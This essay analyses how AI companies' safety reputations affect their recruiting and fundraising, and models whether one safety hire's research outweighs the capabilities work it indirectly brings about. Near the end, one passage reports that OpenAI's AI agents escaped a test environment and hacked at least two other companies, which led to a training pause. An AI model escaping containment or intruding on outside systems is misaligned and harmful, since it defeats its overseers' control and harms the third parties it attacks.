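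OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity. It also promised to publish its research openly and offered recruits the chance to work with well-known colleagues in a new laboratory. Its first researchers are sometimes treated as early evidence that concern about AI attracts talented people, but any of these attractions could have led them to choose OpenAI over well-paid work at Google or Facebook.

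Open publication itself attracts researchers. Nolan's 2026 article reports that DeepMind became less able to attract and keep researchers as it tightened its rules on publishing, and a former engineer said that people who had joined a research laboratory suddenly had to build products. Stern's findings about biologists also support this. OpenAI's early success therefore suggests that a mission can help a new company recruit, but it does not show how much of the appeal came from safety and how much from openness.

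Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, is a purer case because safety is in its name and it has no product whose success could explain its appeal. Nolan's 2025 article repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI offered some staff more than $2 million in bonuses and at least $20 million in extra shares to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence.

However, Sutskever is one of the best-known researchers in the field, and many people would want to work with him whatever he called his company. Murati's start-up did not make safety its main selling point, and it still hired 20 people from OpenAI. A famous founder and shares in a new company can thus attract staff even without a safety mission.

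Safe Superintelligence also lost a co-founder to Meta, despite its safety mission. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Meta hired away Daniel Gross even though the company had raised $1 billion. They say that young AI companies struggle to keep researchers because they offer less cash and have trouble getting enough chips. Thinking Machines has lost more of its founders than Safe Superintelligence, which might mean that a safety mission helps keep people. But with only two companies to compare, the gap could as easily reflect differences between the people who run them.

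### Evidence that would isolate the effect

A survey of researchers who had offers from more than one company would be much more informative than the existing data. It should record the pay, shares, computing power and type of work in each offer, including those they declined. Comparing the offers, as Stern did with biologists' offers, could then show whether candidates chose the company with the better safety reputation when the other terms were similar. The survey would have to be independent and confidential, because Anthropic's interviews assess whether candidates share its mission, which gives candidates a reason to say that they do.

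It would also help to study where staff move just after a safety scandal, counting capabilities staff separately. Suppose 40 capabilities staff leave a company in the six months before a scandal, ten of them for Anthropic, and 60 leave in the six months after. If 15 of the 60 go to Anthropic, its share is still a quarter, and people are probably leaving only because they are unhappy where they are. If 30 go, its share has doubled, which suggests that its reputation is attracting them. The study would also need to rule out that Anthropic released a popular model or raised its pay in the same months. The 2023 crisis on OpenAI's board, the resignations of 2024 and the Pentagon contract of 2026 would all be worth studying this way.

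These studies would measure the effect of a company's whole reputation. Anthropic could estimate the safety team's contribution by comparing how many capabilities researchers applied in the weeks before and after Leike joined, using records that only it has. It could also adapt Hedblom and colleagues' experiment by describing the safety team in a randomly chosen half of its recruiting emails and comparing the replies.

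## Has a safety reputation helped AI companies raise money?

Some people have funded AI companies because they worried about the risks of AI. Others wanted a return and would have backed any company with the same prospects, so a safety reputation attracts them only if they think it will make the company more profitable.

### Investors who cared about safety

The first large example came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers who worked on safety, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers, and that Karnofsky was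 engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Employing safety researchers may have helped OpenAI get the grant, but personal ties and the chance to influence the organisation could have mattered as much.

OpenAI later said that its non-profit had received about $130.5 million in donations altogether, far less than the $1 billion in pledges its founders had announced in 2015. The $30 million grant was therefore nearly a quarter of the total. OpenAI's other backers were rich enough to replace it, but nobody knows whether they would have.

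Anthropic's first investors included people concerned about AI safety. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) dates the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million, to May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on AI risk for years, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with broader interests in technology. Tallinn told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he was glad a safety-focused company existed, but that he thought founding another AI company also spread the technology.

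The next round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led it, and FTX put in about $500 million. Bankman-Fried was giving away money to reduce AI risk at the time, so safety was probably one of his motives. He also received shares, which FTX's bankruptcy administrators later sold for about $1.3 billion. (Much of the money he invested turned out to belong to FTX's customers, and a jury convicted him of fraud.)

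Anthropic could probably have raised the $124 million elsewhere, though perhaps not as quickly. Its founders had helped build GPT-3, and commercial investors were starting to fund such teams. Cohere, a Canadian language model company, raised $125 million in February 2022. Inflection, whose founders included a co-founder of DeepMind, raised $225 million that spring.

The $580 million would have been much harder to replace. Anthropic had no product, and investors had not yet seen from ChatGPT how popular an AI product could be. If Anthropic could otherwise have raised only as much as Inflection did, investors who cared about safety added $355 million, or about 60% of the round. This is a guess based on one other company, but it suggests that a safety reputation can have a large effect on early funding.

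### A company funded on its name

Safe Superintelligence looks like the best evidence that investors will pay for safety alone. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees, and investors valued it at $32 billion the following April. Sutskever had said its first product would be a safe superintelligence.

One of Safe Superintelligence's investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has publicly ridiculed fears about AI risk. The firm also led a $2 billion round for Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's less safety-focused start-up, so it seems to have been paying for famous researchers in both cases. Investors may have valued Safe Superintelligence more highly partly because of its mission, but Sutskever's fame could also explain the difference, as it could for the company's recruiting.

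The name may also have helped the company ask investors for patience. Daniel Gross, then its chief executive, said that it wanted investors who would accept several years of research before any product, and a safety mission is a respectable reason to ask for that. This would affect the terms on which it raised money, even if not the amount.

### Later rounds and revenue

Anthropic's later investors put in far more money than the early ones, and its revenue was growing fast enough to explain why. The table compares Anthropic's valuation with its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). Dubach gives the first two valuations. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the third, which includes shares that employees and others may later receive.

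| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | about $5 billion | $37 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | about $14 billion | $27 |
| November 2026, at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | about $68 billion | $22 |

The company's value rose about eightfold and its revenue nearly fourteenfold, so revenue growth more than accounts for the increase in value. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as they come to expect slower growth, so the last column does not show that a premium for safety has been shrinking.

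Goldman (2026) reports in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that OpenAI had roughly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025. That October, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $500 billion, 2.7 times Anthropic's value a month earlier. Per dollar of revenue, investors therefore valued Anthropic about 10% more highly than OpenAI. Anthropic was growing faster, which could easily explain so small a gap without any effect from its safety reputation.

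Dubach claims that investors paid a "safety premium" for Anthropic between 2021 and 2023, and expects it to shrink now that safety limits what the company can sell and to whom. The claim is plausible for the rounds that Tallinn and Bankman-Fried led, but Dubach offers no data to distinguish a safety premium from ordinary optimism about a talented team.

Many of the later investors also had commercial reasons. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it sold another $26 billion privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All six make chips or sell computing power, so they benefit when Anthropic expands. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes an investment manager who expected the company to win "a large slice of the opportunity" and did not mention safety.

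### Safety in the prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus describes safety as both part of the company's mission and a source of risk. The founders tell prospective shareholders that the company is "deeply values-driven", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The 335-page document has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus. One warning is that a serious accident at any frontier AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation. If that happened, Anthropic's own record would only partly protect its investors.

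Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tries to sound as normal as possible. A company that expected investors to pay extra for caution would probably emphasise it. But lawyers write much of a prospectus with future lawsuits in mind, so its tone is weak evidence about what investors want.

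Outside analysts have paid more attention to who controls Anthropic than to its safety research. Before the company's IPO filing, the investment data company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0. It said the score could move anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on details about the company's legal form, the founders' voting power and the trust that helps choose the board. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, also called the risk a governance issue. He said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

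Investors bought Anthropic's shares knowing that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes and that Amodei had publicly urged the industry to slow down two months earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. The sale is consistent with investors admiring this stance, tolerating it, or doubting that it will ever cost them much.

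### Do customers choose a supplier for its safety record?

A safety reputation could also raise money indirectly by bringing in customers. A bank or a drug company has good reason to want a model that keeps data private and does not produce embarrassing output. But these are product features that a customer can test for without caring whether the supplier is concerned about extinction risk.

Most of the evidence suggests that customers buy based on quality. Goldman attributes much of Anthropic's growth in early 2026 to demand for its coding models. Dubach says Anthropic's contracts with large companies in regulated industries came from direct comparisons between suppliers, and mentions that the insurer AIG reported underwriting some policies eight to ten times faster.

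Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes this to customers disliking several of its Claude models while OpenAI released an impressive rival. If businesses chose Anthropic mainly for its safety record, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. A survey of companies that had compared several suppliers would be better evidence, especially if it distinguished concern about data security from concern about catastrophe.

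### When a safety stance costs money

Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead with consumers. Anthropic has since become less willing to accept such disadvantages alone. In 2026 it revised its safety policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model just because it did not know how to make the model safe.

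The dispute with the Pentagon is a better-documented case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on safety grounds, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to run them, and to surveillance more on civil liberties grounds.

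In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, then designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in March, and its executives described the damage in court filings, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises:

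- The head of public sector sales expected to lose more than $150 million a year in revenue from existing and planned Pentagon contracts.
- The chief commercial officer said that one partner had switched to a rival's model, which ended hopes of more than $100 million in sales. Another customer had cut a $10 million contract in half, and more than 100 had asked worried questions.
- The chief financial officer said that the government's actions could reduce revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars" and make it more expensive to raise funds.

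Anthropic had a strong reason to describe the damage as large, because it was asking a court to stop the government. Most of the figures were forecasts, and the losses that had already happened were small for a company of its size.

The courts have since split. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But in September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that federal contractors who rely on Claude still face legal risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

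Anthropic's total revenue shows no sign of the dispute. It rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The financial chief's forecast could still have been right, because a $3 billion loss would be hard to see in growth this fast. Revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion and would have been $36.2 billion without such a loss, and both figures are more than 13 times the previous year's $2.5 billion. Some customers may also have chosen Anthropic because they admired its refusal, which would hide part of the loss.

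The feared effect on fundraising is equally hard to find. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold about 980 million at $83. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. The next morning a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said on television that the company was still a supply-chain risk, and the price before the market opened was about $88. The shares had been falling since their first hour of trading, though Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) presents his statement and the lower price together. Anthropic had also described the dispute in its prospectus, so investors already knew about it.

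Anthropic's recruiting may have benefited, since Schwarzer moved there from OpenAI during the dispute. Nobody has published figures on whether more people applied to Anthropic or fewer left after the dispute. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government's actions could also hurt its reputation among employees, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

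### The returns that investors give up

Research on impact investing gives some idea of how much extra money a good cause can attract. *Impact Investing*, a 2021 paper by Barber, Morse and Yasuda, compares ordinary venture capital funds with those that aim to do good as well as make a profit. The impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less. The paper estimates from investors' choices between funds that investors knowingly gave up 2.5 to 3.7 points of return a year.

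A company can sell its shares for more to investors who will accept lower returns. Suppose an investor normally wants 25% a year and expects to hold the shares for five years. The shares are worth about 11% more to that investor if they accept 2.5 points less, and about 16% more if they accept 3.7 points less. In a $580 million round made up entirely of such investors, $56 million to $81 million would be a premium for the cause. This is far less than the $355 million suggested by the comparison with Inflection. Bankman-Fried may have cared much more about the cause than a typical impact investor, or he may have expected a higher return than other people did.

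Foundations were among the investors most willing to give up returns, while investors whose legal duties discourage doing so were less willing. This matters in later funding rounds, where investors can include pension funds and large companies that have to answer to other people for the money they invest. A few investors who care about safety also can't raise the share price much if the company needs to sell most of its shares to investors who don't.

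Investors who care about a cause may not care how much good their money does. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2023), Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues gave experienced private investors a choice between a conventional fund and a sustainable one, and varied how much carbon dioxide the sustainable fund would save. The investors would pay much more for the sustainable fund, but not significantly more when it saved ten times as much carbon dioxide. Dedicated impact investors did the same.

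If people judge AI companies this way, a company could earn most of the available premium by being known as the safe one, and doubling its safety research would add little. The investors in the experiment responded to differences in impact when they compared several sustainable funds, so a company might gain from looking safer than its closest rival. Private investors are also a larger audience than before, since Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its public offering for them (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

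### Small companies and large ones

A safety reputation almost certainly accounted for a larger share of the money AI companies raised when they were small. Investors with a known interest in AI risk led Anthropic's first two rounds, which brought in $704 million. That is 0.5% of the $141 billion the company had raised before its public offering, and less than six days of its 2026 revenue.

The early money mattered more than this comparison suggests, because Anthropic needed it to build the models that attracted later investors. But safety-minded investors were not responsible for all the capabilities work that followed. If Anthropic had started with less money, it might have reached the same point a year or two later, and some of its researchers would have done similar work at OpenAI or Google in the meantime.

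The effect could be larger in dollars now. A 1% premium on the $81.3 billion public offering would be worth about $800 million, more than both early rounds together, yet it would be too small to detect in the share price. But Anthropic already had so much cash that another $800 million would hardly change its plans, whereas in 2022 a few hundred million dollars could determine how large a model it could train.

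## How much extra capabilities work does one safety hire cause?

A company's safety reputation could bring in many capabilities researchers while each safety hire brought in almost none. A rough estimate for one hire needs four numbers:

- *N*, the number of capabilities staff the company hires in a year
- *s*, the share of them who would not have come without its safety reputation
- *r*, the share of that reputation due to this one safety hire
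- *x*, the share of the recruits in *s* who would otherwise not have worked on frontier AI

The hire then adds *N* × *s* × *r* × *x* capabilities researchers to the field each year.

Suppose a company makes 500 capabilities hires a year, about 15% of the number of people Anthropic added in the year to September 2026. If the company's reputation for safety persuades 10% of them to join, it brings in 50 people, and if 20% of those are new to frontier AI, it adds ten people to the field each year. An ordinary safety hire who accounts for 1/500 of that reputation would add 0.02 of a researcher a year, or one every 50 years. A famous safety hire who accounts for 5% of it would add 0.5 a year, or one every two years.

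Both figures assume the job would stay empty if the candidate declined. The table subtracts the effect the fallback hire would have had on the company's reputation. All the shares are illustrative.

| Safety hire | Hire's share of the reputation | Fallback hire's share | Extra researchers a year, before subtracting the fallback | After subtracting the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.02 | 0.002 |
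| Famous, with a little-known fallback | 5% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Famous, with a well-known fallback | 5% | 4% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Even the last column may be too high for a famous researcher, who is unlikely to leave the field after declining an offer. When Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, his arrival improved Anthropic's reputation. If a famous candidate would otherwise join a rival, accepting the offer mostly determines which company benefits. The figure of 0.4 applies best to someone who would otherwise work at a university or for a government.

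The table counts recruits, not years of work. If each extra recruit spends five years in the field, one year of an ordinary safety hire's work leads to 0.1 researcher-years of capabilities work before subtracting the fallback. If the recruit would otherwise have entered the field two years later, only those two years count, and the figure is 0.04.

Outsiders can roughly estimate *N*, but the other three numbers are little better than guesses. If all three are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the estimate of 0.02 for an ordinary hire becomes 0.16 or 0.0025.

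### How many recruits does the reputation sway?

Nobody has measured *s*. If Anthropic's 88% acceptance rate for technical offers would fall to 79% without its safety reputation, about one in ten people who now accept would decline. That share seems plausible for Anthropic but too high for a company with a weaker reputation.

Losing those people would shrink the company's capabilities work only if it could not replace them. A company with 500 posts and plenty of good applicants would hire the next 50 on its list. The replacements would probably be a little worse, since the company ranked them lower. If each did 90% as much work, the company would gain the work of only five extra researchers by having the original 50 instead. This applies mainly to ordinary engineers, since a company may have no comparable replacement for a leading researcher.

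### One person's share of the reputation

The average safety employee would account for 1/500 of a company's safety reputation if its 250 safety staff together accounted for half of it, and its founders, promises and past behaviour accounted for the rest.

Among people who worry about extinction, Anthropic's promises may have done more than its research to make working there acceptable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the safety policy would firmly bind the company. He thinks the policy gave them "social license to work at Anthropic", so their friends didn't object. Another critic, Ruben Bloom, recalls employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. These are critics' memories of private conversations, but if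 they are accurate, one more safety researcher would have added little to the acceptance Anthropic had already gained from its promises.

These conversations also suggest how one person could matter more than 1/500. A capabilities researcher may trust a friend on the safety team more than anything the company publishes. If a safety hire persuades one friend to take a capabilities job there every ten years, and one in five such friends is new to frontier AI, the hire adds another 0.02 capabilities researchers a year to frontier AI. That would be as large as an ordinary hire's effect through the company's public reputation.

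Some researchers argue that a company can buy goodwill more cheaply than by funding research on extinction risk. If so, one person's share of the recruiting effect shrinks, for the same reason that a high offset share shrinks the value of a hire's work. Suppose a $5 million charity programme would attract the same recruits as the extinction-risk team. A company that lost the team could start the programme instead, so the team would be saving the company $5 million but would not be responsible for any recruits. Hedblom and colleagues found that emails about charity do attract some people.

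But a charity programme might not impress the skilled machine-learning researchers who take extinction risk seriously. How much that matters depends on how many of them there are, and a recent open letter gives some idea. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of AI advancing "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Andrew Trask divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and roughly estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

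The share among researchers is probably higher, because the totals include sales and office staff, and because some worried people will not have signed. The signers included valuable researchers, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But signing the letter doesn't show that someone chose an employer for its safety record. Several senior signers work at Meta, so at least some worried researchers don't insist on an employer known for safety.

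### When a safety researcher resigns

Few people outside a company notice when it hires an ordinary safety researcher, but a resignation in protest can make the news, and the person who resigns can describe what happened inside. OpenAI seems to have thought such criticism would be damaging. Until 2024, departing staff risked losing their shares under its exit agreements unless they promised not to disparage the company.

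Suppose a public resignation damages the company's reputation ten times as much as an ordinary hire improves it, and both effects last equally long. A one-in-ten chance of such a resignation then cancels the hire's expected benefit to the company's reputation, and a higher chance makes the net effect negative. If the fallback hire cares less about the risk, they are less likely to resign over it, so accepting the job in their place may make a damaging resignation more likely.

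Resignations may not do that much damage, however. OpenAI kept growing quickly after the resignations of 2024, and Krueger and colleagues' results for Swedish companies suggest that bad news and a good record affect pay by similar amounts. But those results describe whole companies. For one person, the difference between the effects of resigning and joining is probably larger, because a typical hire attracts almost no attention.

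### Moving researchers between companies

In the example, 80% of the recruits swayed by the reputation would have worked on frontier AI anyway. An ordinary safety hire therefore moves 0.08 of a researcher a year between companies, four times the 0.02 it adds to the field. Moving researchers between companies can still affect the total amount of capabilities work.

A researcher may do more at a company with better colleagues or more computing power. If a move makes each person 10% more productive, that adds the equivalent of another 0.008 of a researcher to the 0.08. The gain is probably small when both companies are at the frontier, and it can be negative if the new employer has fewer chips.

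The old employer's vacancy could matter more. Suppose a researcher leaves Company B for Company A. If A would otherwise have hired someone else, that person is still available to fill the vacancy at B, and the field stays the same size. If A created the post only because it could get this researcher, B has to find a replacement elsewhere. If half of such replacements are new to frontier AI, the ordinary hire's total rises from 0.02 to 0.06. An estimate based only on where A's recruits came from would miss most of that total.

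B may instead raise pay to keep its researchers, as OpenAI did when Meta bid for its staff. Higher pay across the field could attract people from universities and finance. But it also uses money that companies could have spent on computing power, and if very few people have the necessary skills, it mostly makes existing researchers richer.

Moving researchers can also change which company leads. This could reduce the risk if a careful company gained a large lead and used it to slow down. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, says that a few developers far ahead of everyone else could conceivably slow AI development somewhat. But he also believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A small lead might therefore make little difference, and 0.08 of a researcher a year will not create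 a large one. The recruits could also increase the risk by helping a careful company catch up with a careless one, which might then hurry.

Some of the 20% who are new to frontier AI might otherwise have done safety work at a university or a charity. When a company recruits one of them for capabilities work, the field also loses a safety researcher, which the 0.02 does not include.

### What do safety-minded recruits do once inside?

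Capabilities researchers who join a company for its safety record probably care more about safety than the people it would otherwise have hired. In the example, the company gains five researchers who care about safety for every one its reputation adds to the field. The ratio is the same for ordinary and famous safety hires, because *r* multiplies both numbers. But four of the five would otherwise have worked at other frontier companies. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how much influence these researchers have and where they would have the most.

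Employees have shown at least once that they can decide who runs an AI company. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The staff wrote in the letter that Microsoft had promised them all jobs, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Altman was reinstated within days.

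The staff may have signed for reasons other than safety. They had a financial reason, because OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares. The Information reported that three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower valuation. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* cites a Business Insider interview in which another former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Some staff also felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*. In the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, one person pointed out that if Altman returned, nobody would want to be among the few who had not asked for him.

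Only 23 employees did not sign. If OpenAI already had the roughly 30 AGI safety staff whom Kokotajlo later described, at least about seven of them signed. The threat was powerful because nearly everyone signed and a rich company had offered to hire them all. A minority that wanted a delay for safety reasons would rarely have such broad support or such an offer.

*Pacing the Frontier* is better evidence of concern about safety. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The signers came from nearly a dozen companies, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Many of them lead capabilities work, so the concern extends well beyond the safety teams. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI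 and Anthropic supported the request and Meta declined to comment.

The letter is weaker evidence about whether staff can make their own employers more cautious. As Mowshowitz stresses, the signers asked for preparations, not for anyone to slow down now. Anthropic's staff risked little by signing, since Amodei had signed too. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment, saying he would like AI companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily.

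OpenAI did pause some training that summer, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said a security breach forced the pause. The company had discovered that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Worried employees may have made the decision to pause easier, but no one has shown that they caused it.

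Staff have had less success when they asked their employers to give up business. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter did not stop OpenAI from agreeing to supply models for classified work.

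Anthropic's safety policy is a harder case to interpret. Anthropic probably has the largest share of safety-minded staff of any frontier AI company, but it dropped its strongest safety promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, had set AI capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe these safeguards as necessary to keep risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not provide them, it was supposed to pause. But under an escape clause, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level first without equivalent safeguards.

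Anthropic (2026) replaced the promise with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. It gave three reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had reached a dangerous level, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (repeated in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). Five months later, Kaplan signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks governments to help address the same competitive pressure.

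Karnofsky, one of Anthropic's safety-minded staff, led the change, even though it looks like a defeat for them. He writes that he had spent about a year pushing for it and thinks it will reduce risk. Under the old policy, he says, admitting that a model had crossed the next threshold would have forced Anthropic to stop while other companies carried on. He felt enormous pressure to find that models were not dangerous, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

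Karnofsky also gives an example of what insiders can achieve. Anthropic needed many teams to cooperate to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. He believes its protections would have been weaker without something very much like the old policy, because everyone knew the goal had leadership's support. Safety-minded staff got the company to do expensive work, but they did not preserve a commitment that might have stopped it from training new models. How bad that is depends on whether a pause by Anthropic alone would have reduced the risk. Even Habryka, who wants Anthropic to stop scaling up its models, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that pausing because of it would have been wrong, but he still wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

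Karnofsky's influence is weak evidence of what a new capabilities recruit could do. He used to run Open Philanthropy, he helped develop the idea behind these policies before he joined, and he has family ties to Anthropic's founders. A junior engineer can refuse only so many requests before losing the job. New recruits may also change their minds once they are surrounded by people who believe in the company. One forum commenter describes a friend who thought carefully about the risks and decided their alignment work at OpenAI was doing good. A few months after leaving, the friend was aghast at the concerns they had dismissed. Recruits can also influence their colleagues, as in Shiller's argument about lunch with a worried coworker. Both views rest only on anecdote or intuition, and nobody has surveyed recruits before they join and again a few years later.

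## How far do the indirect effects offset the value of the research?

To compare the research with the indirect effects, it helps to measure both in years of work by a safety researcher. The net value of employing a safety hire for one year is then

net value = (1 − φ) − *h*(*F* + *R*)

The term 1 − φ is the research the company would not otherwise have bought. *F* is the change the hire makes to capabilities spending (Δ*C* in the budget formula), divided by the yearly cost of a capabilities researcher. *R* is the capabilities work the hire adds by improving the company's reputation, also in researcher-years. The harm ratio, *h*, is the harm from one researcher-year of capabilities work divided by the good from one researcher-year of safety research. If *h* is 0.2, five years of capabilities work cancel one year of safety research.

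### The offset share appears twice

Suppose a capabilities researcher costs $1.5 million a year and the other figures stay the same: the safety hire costs $1.0 million, the same output would cost $1.3 million another way, and 60% of any spare money goes to capabilities work. If the company would have bought half of the research anyway, its capabilities spending falls by $210,000, so *F* is −0.14. With an ordinary hire's *R* of 0.02, the company does 0.12 fewer researcher-years of capabilities work and gains half a year of safety research. The net value is therefore positive however harmful capabilities work is.

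If the company would have bought 90% of the research anyway, its capabilities spending rises by $102,000 and *F* is 0.068. The hire adds only a tenth of a year of research, and the indirect effects outweigh it if *h* is above about 1.1.

A hire frees the most money when the company would have bought the research anyway, which is also when the hire adds the least research. A critic who argues that the company would have paid for the work anyway has a good reason to call the job pointless, but a weaker one to call it very harmful. If φ is 1 and *h* is 0.2, the net harm from a year of the job is equivalent to losing about ten days of a safety researcher's work.

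| Hire | φ | *F* | *R* | Net harm if *h* is above | Research cancelled if *h* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, company pays | 0.5 | −0.14 | 0.02 | never | none |
| Ordinary, company pays | 0.9 | 0.068 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 18% |
| Famous, company pays | 0.5 | −0.14 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 14% |
| Ordinary, donor pays | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 11% |
| Ordinary, donor pays | 0.9 | 0.468 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 98% |

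The outcome is worst when a donor pays for the researcher and the offset share is high, because the donor funds very little extra research and the company keeps most of the money.

The result in the top row assumes that money is scarce, so that most of the hire's net cost comes out of capabilities work. At a company with as much cash as Anthropic, *k* may be close to zero, and *F* would be too. The hire in the top row would then do net harm if *h* were above 25. For the salaried hire with an offset share of 0.9, plentiful cash raises the break-even *h* from 1.1 to 5.

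*F* can be much larger when a hire frees engineers' time. Suppose capabilities engineers were already doing 90% of the safety work the new hire will do, and they go back to building models when the hire arrives. If the company has plenty of cash but too few engineers, *F* is about 0.9. Each year of the hire's work then adds about 0.1 years of safety research and 0.9 years of capabilities work, and does net harm if *h* is above about 0.11.

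The result for a famous hire depends on how long the recruits stay. An *R* of 0.5 counts only one year of work from each recruit. If recruits stay for five years and would otherwise never have entered the field, *R* is 2.5 and the break-even *h* falls from 1.4 to 0.2. But if the fallback hire is also well known, the famous hire adds only 0.1 recruits a year, or 0.5 researcher-years at five years each, which brings the break-even *h* back to 1.4.

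A famous researcher's work may also be worth more than one unit a year. If the output, the salary and the cost of the alternative were each triple their values in the table, and *R* were 0.5, the hire would do net harm only if *h* were above 19.

### Estimating the harm ratio

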